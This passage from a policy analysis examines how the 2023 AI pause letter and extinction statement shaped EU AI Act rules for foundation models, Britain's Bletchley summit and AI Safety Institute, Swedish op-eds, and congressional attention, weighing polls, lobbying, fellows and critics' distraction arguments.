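Explaining why they wrote, the members first said that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the past year, had prompted them "to pause and reflect on our work". They then said they had taken note of the open letter. Governments were already dealing with ChatGPT for other reasons. TNW reported that Italy had temporarily banned it, and that France and Spain had opened investigations over data privacy.

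The reply contained one firm promise, to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", such as GPT-4, into the AI Act. The members also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit on very powerful AI. They wanted officials to agree on a preliminary agenda at the next meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. That meeting, held in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May, produced plans for a voluntary code of conduct but no summit.

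Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters he was delighted. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he said of the charge of alarmism. He added that a key goal of the letter had been to bring policymaking and regulation into mainstream conversation. The letter had achieved that, but it had asked for a pause, and more than 26,000 people had signed it by then.

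### How the foundation-model rules developed

The 2021 draft concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and placed the heaviest duties on the riskiest. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, and European lawmakers had noticed the problem before the warnings of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported in March that, a few months earlier, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had wanted general-purpose systems to meet the standards for high-risk systems if people could use them in high-risk ways. Critics thought the Council's definition was too vague and feared that the legal burden would crush open-source projects. Parliament's rapporteurs presented their own version on 14 March, fifteen days before newspapers reported the pause letter.

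Critics of the letter also put pressure on European lawmakers. Hendrix reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (2023) on a separate appeal, published on 13 April, whose supporters included Timnit Gebru. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about the main danger of large models, but both wanted the Act to cover such models.

| Date | Event | Treatment of general-purpose models |
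|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its draft | No specific rules |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its position | High-risk standards where a high-risk use is possible |
| 14 March 2023 | Parliament's rapporteurs present their version | Their own rules for general-purpose AI |
| 29 March | Newspapers report the pause letter | |
| 17 April | Twelve members publish their reply | Promise of rules tailored to foundation models |
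| 14 June | Parliament adopts its position | Duties for every foundation-model provider |
| 9 December | Negotiators reach a deal | Basic duties for most providers, extra duties for the most powerful models |

The members kept their promise within weeks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called the duties on foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament defined these models as ones trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list did not include extinction, and most of these concerns had shaped the Act since 2021.

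The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, argued for this approach in commercial terms. In a July 2023 paper for the final negotiations, it compared AI with aviation, where it said heavy regulation had helped cut fatality risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It praised Parliament for placing most of the responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose systems, because smaller European firms would then know more about the technology they were buying.

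The rules on foundation models were nearly dropped in November, when France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of legal duties. Negotiators settled on narrower rules than those in Parliament's text. A December note from the Council of the EU (2023) describes the compromise as containing "only very limited obligations" and relying on codes of practice, with numerical thresholds to identify the models that posed "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) would also have exempted openly published models from most of the rules.

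Under the final Act, which Parliament passed on 13 March 2024, providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models pose systemic risks must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Regulators presume that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

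The warnings had the most influence on this higher tier. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, lists the dangers the tier addresses. They include biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Lawmakers took these from what they called international approaches, and they closely resemble the White House's list of July 2023. European lawmakers therefore seem to have borrowed the idea of losing control more from other governments than from newspapers. The tier also served a commercial purpose, because limiting the strictest duties to a few very large models spared most European companies from them.

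The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The previous month, the Commission had published a voluntary code to help companies comply. Its safety chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that providers of the most powerful models should always assess. Of the official texts that followed the warnings, the code came closest to requiring companies to routinely address the pause letter's central fear. It was published more than two years after the letter, under a law whose drafters had begun work on general-purpose AI before the letter appeared.

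### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen said AI would improve healthcare and productivity, then warned of "very real threats" and read out the extinction statement in full (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

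This is direct evidence that the statement reached the head of the Commission, but it had little time to influence the law she was promoting. Parliament had adopted its position three months earlier, and the Commission had written the original draft without such a warning in mind. The statement gave her a more dramatic argument for a proposal she already supported. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their models, which is hard to reconcile with seriously wanting to slow AI down.

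### Swedish politicians leave the argument to others

Politicians led the debate about AI in Brussels, but in at least one member state they left most of the public argument to others. Bruinsma and colleagues searched for opinion articles on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318, but many mentioned AI only as an example, and just 74 were really about it. Three native Swedish speakers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, divided the articles among themselves and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

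Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, more than any other group. Companies wrote 15, politicians 14 and campaign groups ten, and the other four had authors from both universities and companies. None of the politicians wrote about long-term risk, and most of their articles did not argue about risk at all. The paper's breakdown by risk adds up to only 12 articles by politicians, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

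Thirty-one articles focused mainly on short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 on long-term or existential risks. Both kinds became more common from early 2023, but articles on short-term risks increased much more. A few people wrote most of the existential warnings, including a mathematician who wrote four. No computer scientist wrote any. One alarming article, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared in February 2023, so Swedish readers had seen the argument before the pause letter.

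The study covers a small number of articles by people who chose to write for newspapers, and politicians can also speak elsewhere. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one that called talk of AI dangers scaremongering that hid the real problems. The paper discloses this, and her colleagues classified both articles. The results still fit the pattern in Brussels, where the members who replied to the pause letter took up its subject but distanced themselves from its more extreme claims. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the important decisions were being made at EU level, which would give Swedish politicians less reason to campaign on AI at home.

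### Britain's change of emphasis

On 29 March 2023, the day newspapers reported the pause letter, the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed no new law and no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for competition, equality and workplace safety, would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. The white paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of an unlikely but very damaging risk.

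In April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. At that stage its purpose was partly industrial, because ministers wanted Britain to have the expertise to build such models as well as use them safely.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's language on AI changed in May. On 24 May he met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". All three executives signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later. Sunak responded publicly that people would be worried by the reports and that he wanted to reassure them the government was looking at the matter carefully. On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

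Of the three places, the link between a warning and a government decision was most direct in Britain. Sunak referred to the news reports himself, and his government announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement. But he had used the word "existential" before the statement appeared, after talking privately to the people who were about to sign it. He also had other motives. At London Tech Week on 12 June, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which also suited a country trying to attract investment outside the EU.

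Ian Hogarth was another link between the press and the government. He took charge of the taskforce in June, two months after his essay in the Financial Times. By September the government had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it focused on the dangers of the most advanced models.

Members of Parliament gave existential risk less prominence than Sunak did. In August the House of Commons science and technology committee published an interim report on twelve challenges that AI posed for government. It listed bias first, privacy second and the existential challenge last. The committee asked ministers to put a narrowly focused AI bill in the King's Speech, the annual list of planned legislation. Ministers did not include one in the speech on 7 November, five days after the summit ended.

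Sunak gave his reasons in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. Like von der Leyen, he quoted the extinction statement. He warned that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. But he said nobody needed to be "losing sleep over" this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he would not "rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and announced an AI Safety Institute to examine their models.

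Sunak treated uncertainty about extinction as a reason for research, while supporters of the pause letter had treated it as a reason to pause development. A sceptic could accept Sunak's position without believing the warnings, because testing costs little and does not require banning anything.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government had said beforehand that it would focus on the dangers of people deliberately misusing the most advanced AI or losing control of it. It acknowledged bias, misinformation and job losses, but said other international forums were better suited to address them.

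The first day's discussions followed that plan. Four round tables dealt with risks:

- misuse of advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks
- sudden and unpredictable improvements in what models can do
- loss of human control
- the effects of advanced AI on society, including elections, bias, crime and inequality

Three of the first four round tables were about extreme risks. Only the fourth covered damage AI was already doing, and it combined several large subjects in one session. Another four round tables discussed what companies, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do next. The British organisers gave extreme risks a much larger share of the programme than Schumer did in his Senate forums.

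According to Stanford HAI, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, which made it more balanced than the summit's programme. It created no obligations. On the second day, several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but they had no legal duty to do so. Stanford HAI describes reactions to the summit as mixed, because some experts wanted more ambitious policies.

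The AI Safety Institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, which already had staff, money and promises of early access from the main companies. It tests models for dangerous abilities, effects on society, weak security and loss of control. The institute cannot stop a company releasing a model, because ministers chose not to make it a regulator. If it finds that a model is dangerous, it can only tell the company and the minister.

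At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments including those of Japan, France, Germany and Canada pledged their own institutes like Britain's AI Safety Institute. The Labour government elected in Britain in July 2024 kept the institute its predecessor had founded, though it cancelled £1.3 billion of planned technology spending, including £500 million for computing power that AI researchers would have used. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security.

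### Counting what legislators said

Britain's Parliament appeared to discuss AI more than any other legislature in 2023, though it did not pass a general AI law. Stanford HAI's keyword search of legislative records from 80 countries found 2,175 mentions of AI that year, up from 1,247 in 2022. Britain had 405, the United States 240 and Australia 227.

A year later the AI Index gave the 2023 world total as 1,557, down 28% from its earlier figure. Stanford HAI had reduced its sample to 75 countries and territories and now counted several mentions in one legislative session as one. It nevertheless called the resulting differences minor.

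| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| World total for 2023 | 2,175 | 1,557 |
| Places searched | 80 | 75 |
| Repeated mentions in one session | Counted separately | Counted once |
| Britain, running total | 1,490 (2016–23) | 710 (2016–24) |
| Spain, running total | 886 (2016–23) | 1,200 (2016–24) |

The change affected countries unevenly. Spain's total rose by 314, exactly the number of mentions it recorded in 2024, so the new method seems not to have changed its earlier figures. Britain's total fell by more than half even though it now covered an extra year. If Britain's 2023 figure shrank in the same proportion, its 405 mentions came from between 160 and 195 sessions. The American total also fell, and Stanford HAI has not published revised national figures for 2023, so it is unclear whether Britain still leads.

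Neither count separates speeches about extinction from questions about hospital scanners. The figures show that legislators talked more about AI after ChatGPT appeared, and Stanford HAI interprets them the same way. The figures also leave out the European Parliament, whose members were amending the AI Act that year, because Stanford HAI searched only the records of national and territorial legislatures.

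## How much of the rise in attention was due to the warnings rather than to ChatGPT, lobbying or private briefings?

Congress paid far more attention to AI in 2023 than in 2022. Its members may have been influenced by trying ChatGPT, reading about the extinction warnings, hearing from company lobbyists or getting private advice from experts. Some of these influences can't explain particular events because they came later.

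### What the dates rule out

The table shows which possible causes came early enough to contribute to each event.

| Event in 2023 | ChatGPT (November 2022) | Pause letter (in the news from 29 March) | Extinction statement (30 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March: Senate committee hearing on AI | Yes | No | No |
| April: Schumer promises bipartisan AI legislation | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 May: Altman testifies | Yes | Yes | No |
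| 17 May: Schumer's group of four senators first meets | Yes | Yes | No |
| June: Schumer presents his plan for legislation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 July: Bengio, Russell and Amodei testify | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporters sometimes overlooked this order of events. In the week of the extinction statement, Gopal Ratnam of CQ-Roll Call wrote that Schumer "appears to have heard the message", and quoted him telling the Senate that there was "no time for waste or delay". Schumer had made those remarks on 18 May, twelve days before the statement came out, as the article notes.

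Altman's testimony is more likely to have influenced what Schumer said that week, but it did not start Schumer's work on AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Schumer had promised legislation in April and had recruited Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich before Altman appeared. The four senators also knew in advance that Altman would ask Congress for regulation.

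Altman, Hinton and others held their views well before they signed the extinction statement, and could have shared them with lawmakers in private before the public heard them. News coverage of the statement therefore cannot explain any legislative attention before 30 May, but the signatories' opinions might.

The dates are even less useful for separating the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter. News of the letter came only about two weeks after GPT-4's release in March, and a committee usually needs longer than that to choose a subject and invite witnesses.

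### Who tweeted first

Researchers can sometimes separate causes that overlap in one year by looking at many years. Schiff tried this with 1,477 congressional tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019. He compared them, week by week, with 4.9 million public tweets that used #AI. He also included 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" to represent the news media.

Schiff used keywords to sort tweets and Times articles into his innovation, ethics and competition frames, and each could fit more than one. The average Times article matched more than two of the three frames, probably because articles are much longer than tweets. The frames are therefore better at distinguishing between tweets than between articles.

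He first compared two groups at a time within the same week. The table shows how much more than usual Congress tweeted about AI in weeks when another group's attention rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Group whose attention rose | All AI tweets by Congress | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
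|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 22.4% (0.003) | 20.2% (0.015) | 13.1% (0.149) | 3.7% (0.733) |
| New York Times | 13.1% (0.024) | 18.0% (0.012) | 13.6% (0.079) | 3.7% (0.736) |

Public tweeting and Times coverage both predicted congressional attention, but public tweeting was the stronger predictor. On innovation, the two were almost equally strong. Times coverage had no measurable relation to how much the public tweeted, which is some evidence against the idea that newspapers influence Congress by first getting the public to talk about a subject.

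A comparison within one week cannot show who moved first, and attention from Congress also predicted more Times coverage. Schiff therefore used a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from the recent past of all the groups together. For Congress, the equation is:

C<sub>t</sub> = a + b<sub>1</sub>C<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>C<sub>t−2</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>P<sub>t−1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>P<sub>t−2</sub> + d<sub>1</sub>N<sub>t−1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>N<sub>t−2</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

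C, P and N are AI tweets from Congress, AI tweets from the public and AI articles in the Times in week t, and e is the part the equation fails to predict. Two matching equations predict P and N. If the c terms are positive, the public's tweets from the previous two weeks improve a forecast of Congress's tweets beyond what earlier tweets from Congress and earlier Times articles can predict. The d terms play the same role for Times articles. Schiff then simulated a sudden jump in one group's attention and calculated how the others would respond over the following weeks.

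The public led Congress on this test too, accounting for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention, while Congress did not lead the public. The Times had a smaller effect, with a margin of error that included zero, so the media showed no comparable lead. The public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

Schiff's study did not have a frame for extinction. Extinction is closer to ethics than to innovation, because warnings about extinction and ethics both emphasise danger and usually lead to demands for restrictions. If lawmakers had behaved in 2023 as they did in 2017 to 2019, public alarm about extinction would have been one of the less effective ways of getting their attention. But "the public" in this study means people who tagged their tweets #AI, and Schiff acknowledges that they are not typical of the population.

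Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used the same statistical method on a wider range of issues and reached a different conclusion about the media. They used software to group 651,116 tweets by members of the 2013–14 Congress by topic, then tracked 46 political issues, from gun violence to Ebola, day by day. They compared members with four groups of Twitter users: a random sample of Americans, people who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party, identified by the politicians they followed. They used the tweets of 36 large news outlets to represent the media.

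Members of Congress followed their own party's supporters most closely. When Democratic supporters gave an issue ten percentage points more of their attention for one day, the model predicted that Democrats in Congress would add about three points over the next 15 days. The same rise among the random sample predicted an increase of about two points. Barberá and colleagues also found that Congress followed news outlets more than the reverse.

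Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Barberá and colleagues used daily data and Schiff used weekly data, so Schiff's lagged model would not count a member who reads an article on Monday and tweets on Tuesday as following the Times. Barberá and colleagues also used 36 outlets instead of one. Findings can also vary by subject. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, by Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2022), cites earlier research showing that how closely congressional tweets match the New York Times depends on the policy area.

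Neither study settles what happened in 2023, because both cover periods before ChatGPT existed and both measure tweets, which take less effort than hearings. Schiff also argued that Congress and the public probably had few outside influences drawing their attention to AI, apart from the media and each other. That was reasonable for 2017 to 2019, but in 2023 everyone was reacting to the same new products, a problem that more recent data would not fix.

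Suppose that newspapers, the Future of Life Institute and a Senate subcommittee had all responded independently to GPT-4: the newspapers within a day, the institute with its letter within about a week, and the subcommittee within two months. A vector autoregression would show that news coverage and the letter "led" Congress, although neither had influenced it, because the method detects who moved first and newspapers nearly always move faster than committees.

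### Did the warnings alarm the public?

If coverage influenced Congress through voters, it should first have changed what readers thought. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested this in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults online and showed each group of 50 one of seven articles or videos. These included Yudkowsky's article in Time, a CNN interview with Stuart Russell about the pause, and a Fox News video on the White House's response to concerns about AI. Before and after seeing the item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely extinction was, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

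All seven items had some effect. An Economist item raised awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction among 52% of its group, and the two Fox News items did so among about 30%. The average estimate of the probability of extinction rose most after Yudkowsky's article, by 11 points. It rose by about four points, one of the smallest increases, after a Time article co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten.

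These results show that a person who has just read a warning is more likely to mention it. Participants answered straight away and the Observatory did not question them again, so whether the effect lasts is unknown. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. With 50 people in each group, the gap between the Economist's 52% and CNN's 48% is two people, so differences this small mean little.

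The Observatory had run a similar experiment in December 2022, so it could compare participants' answers from before they were shown anything. The share who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9% in December to 12.3% in April 2023. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%.) The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT might be responsible. At least 80% of the April participants had heard of ChatGPT, and the pause letter had been in the news for at most a few weeks.

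National polls are better evidence of what lawmakers might have heard from voters. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll took place five days after the pause letter made the news, and there is no comparable figure from before the letter. Later that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

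When YouGov repeated the question on 20 November, the total had fallen from 46% to 43%, despite Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit in between. In later YouGov polls it was 39% in 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The warnings may have helped to produce the first figure, but months of further coverage did not raise it.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023 and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June. The polls are useful because Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fell between them. In June, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed, but daily worry about AI had hardly changed since April. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. If one person were picked at random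 from each poll, there would be a 52% chance that the June respondent was the more worried, where 50% means no difference.

Rethink Priorities also found that answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is asked. In April, 66% of respondents called extinction "not at all likely". In June, when respondents had to give a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the most common was about 1%. It is easy to agree with a sentence signed by famous scientists, and a senator can infer little from that agreement about how anyone will vote.

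General unease about AI did grow. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a survey of 11,201 adults in the summer of 2023, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the increasing use of AI, up from 38% in December 2022. Concern rose both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard only a little. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the concerns could include privacy or jobs. The eight months between its surveys also cover both ChatGPT's rapid spread and all the best-known warnings.

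Senators could have learned of some polls directly from the news. The day after Altman testified, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) gave them a striking figure to quote and credited ChatGPT with bringing AI to the forefront of public debate.

Some people think the warnings were right but failed to move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The paper attributes the low interest in the extinction warnings to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of such a disaster.

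Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

Their case is stronger on campaigning than on the events of 2023. Search trends usually show interest relative to a term's own peak, so one large spike can make earlier interest look tiny. People can also read a front-page story about extinction without searching for the phrase. The test measured what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative in 2025, when the subject was no longer new. Still, the searches and the polls agree, and it is hard to find evidence of public alarm broad enough to have forced Congress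 to act.

A small group of worried voters could have influenced Congress without moving the national polls. Barberá and colleagues found that lawmakers follow their own supporters much more than the general public, and Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was scary. A few dozen such conversations might influence a senator. No survey from that period asked voters whether they had contacted Congress about AI, so Blumenthal's account is the best evidence for this kind of influence.

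### Trying ChatGPT

Senators could see for themselves what ChatGPT could do, and several used it to prepare for hearings. Senator Todd Young told Bloomberg Government that the new AI had "hit most of us like a big bang", whereas lawmakers had spent years refining the semiconductor law he had helped to negotiate. He added that he and his colleagues knew people would expect them to respond. A new product alone could create that pressure to act.

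Schumer's partners had also been interested in AI since before the warnings of 2023. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and Young had co-sponsored an AI bill in 2017. Rounds had watched AI-guided cancer treatment extend his wife's life by about five months, and said that AI was "not something that we should be afraid of". This helps explain why these particular senators led the work.

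ChatGPT is the best explanation for how many lawmakers took up AI that year, since it came before every event in the table and affected all the lawmakers at once. It explains less well why some of them talked about catastrophe. Young said that one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI might help someone develop "a wickedly lethal biological weapon". He wouldn't have learned that by asking a chatbot to write a speech, so he must have heard it from an expert, a briefing or the news.

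### Private meetings and company lobbying

Schumer said that he and his staff had met more than 100 company heads, scientists and other experts by the end of May. Three closed briefings for senators followed over the summer, and then the Insight Forums. In June, as the briefings began, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI was not like labour, healthcare or defence, "where Congress has a long history we can work off of". Lawmakers with little experience of a subject tend to rely heavily on whoever explains it to them.

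Some of those people had also issued the public warnings. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, was one of 23 experts at the second forum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Schumer may have invited Tegmark because the letter had made him famous, because he is a professor at MIT, or both. If it was the letter, the news coverage helped get him invited, so it would be a mistake to treat the coverage and the briefing as competing explanations for what influenced senators.

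Private sessions could also calm people. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Young warned after the forum on doomsday scenarios against treating the risk as either "doomsday level" or not. Rounds said the summer briefings were meant to make senators comfortable with AI so that they would not see it as "a boogeyman".

Companies had an interest in the outcome but wanted different things. Altman asked senators to license powerful models, and the following week told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. IBM opposed a new agency. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that licensing "looks like picking winners". Lobbying with such mixed aims is more likely to have influenced the content of bills than the amount of attention AI received. Lobbyists also tend to get involved once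 a law looks likely, so an increase in lobbying could as easily be a result of attention in Congress as a cause.

### Fellows in Senate offices

Congressional fellows working in the senators' own offices were another possible influence. POLITICO investigated fellows whose salaries came from outside Congress in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published on 13 October 2023. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work for the government. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had long worked on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

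Bordelon found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others had worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and several federal departments.

The investigation also found that on 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Altman proposed licensing to the Senate four weeks later. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study the risks of advanced AI.

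The people named in the article disputed what it implied:

- Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe.
- Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people for their belief in long-term risks, or direct them to particular offices.
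- RAND confirmed Alstott's email, said that he had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, and denied that any funder influenced its analysis.
- Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing, but said the senator made his own decisions.
- Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy.
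- Rounds's office did not respond.

These organisations and offices had good reason to play down outside influence. There is also some evidence against Zwetsloot's account of how Horizon chose people. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview.

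The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon less dramatically, as an attempt to give policymakers staff who understand technology, with placements of one or two years. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space. Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first 15 fellows and Horizon listed its own online, although Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" gaining influence. The article led to public anger about who was paying the fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also gave substantial support to a separate group of congressional AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

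Bordelon's reporting shows that fellows had access. It does not show that any senator changed position after a fellow arrived, though influence is harder to document than access. Offices already interested in AI would also be the most likely to want an AI fellow, and Heinrich was interested in AI before Horizon existed.

The later evidence is mixed. Blumenthal's September 2023 framework included licensing, as Alstott's plan had, but others had proposed it too. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others that month "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and in 2024 he proposed federal oversight of the largest models. This is the clearest sign that someone in this network influenced a senator, though it happened at a public hearing. But Heinrich, Rounds and Young all had Horizon fellows, and Roll Call reported that the roadmap they wrote with Schumer in May 2024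 "largely sidestepped" the existential threat. If the fellows' main purpose was to put extinction at the top of the Senate's agenda, they did not succeed where they had the best access.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the center organised the extinction statement. The same donor was therefore partly behind both the press coverage and the private advice, so adding up their effects as if they were independent would be misleading.

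### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would compare members of Congress with each other, week by week, from late 2022 to the end of 2023. The national total shows only a single upward trend, whereas the more than 500 members would have differed in how much they read about the warnings, whether they attended briefings and whether they had fellows.

Researchers would count two things separately in speeches, hearings, press releases and letters: any mention of AI, and any mention of extinction or loss of control. People would have to check the second count by hand, because keyword searches miss transcription errors. The basic equation would be:

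A<sub>i,t</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>t</sub> + βN<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γB<sub>i,t−1</sub> + δF<sub>i,t</sub> + e<sub>i,t</sub>

A is how often member i raised the subject in week t, m is the member's usual level of interest, and w is the effect of anything that affected every member that week, such as the release of GPT-4. N measures coverage of the warnings in the member's home-state news outlets the week before. B is whether the member or a senior aide attended a briefing, and F is whether the office had an outside-funded fellow. The coefficients β, γ and δ would then estimate how much coverage, briefings and fellows each added.

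Editors might cover AI more in states whose senators already talk about it, so researchers would need differences in coverage unrelated to the senators' interest in AI. Competing news could provide them. A New York grand jury indicted Donald Trump on 30 March, the day after the first reports of the pause letter, and some local papers and stations would have had less room for AI than others. If coverage mattered, members of Congress from those places should have said less about the letter.

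The fairest way to measure the fellows' effect would be to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one, before and after the fellows arrived. Horizon would have to share its records of which offices applied. Researchers could also compare the wording of Alstott's plan with later bills. The effect of briefings and lobbying would be harder to measure because the Senate has not published a full list of Schumer's 100 or more meetings, Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and lobbying reports list the chamber a firm contacted but not the office.

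The researchers should run the equation both with and without briefings. If Tegmark was invited because of coverage of the pause letter, holding briefings constant would remove part of that coverage's effect. Interviews with the staff who drew up the invitation lists could establish how often coverage led to an invitation.

Even with all these records, the study would underestimate the effect of the national press. Nearly every Senate office could see the New York Times story about Hinton on the same day, so w would include the story's effect along with ChatGPT's, and comparing members could not separate the two.

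## Did the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

On 5 June 2023, six days after the extinction statement, Meredith Whittaker told an audience in Berlin that there was no evidence AI was on the brink of "malevolent superintelligence". Whittaker, a former Google researcher, is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (Meyer, 2023) reports that she saw the warnings as an attempt to distract from bias, disinformation and AI software that scans people's phones to get round encryption.

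Other critics soon made the same charge. Whittaker spoke that month of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked the debate about regulation. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit algorithms, said a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

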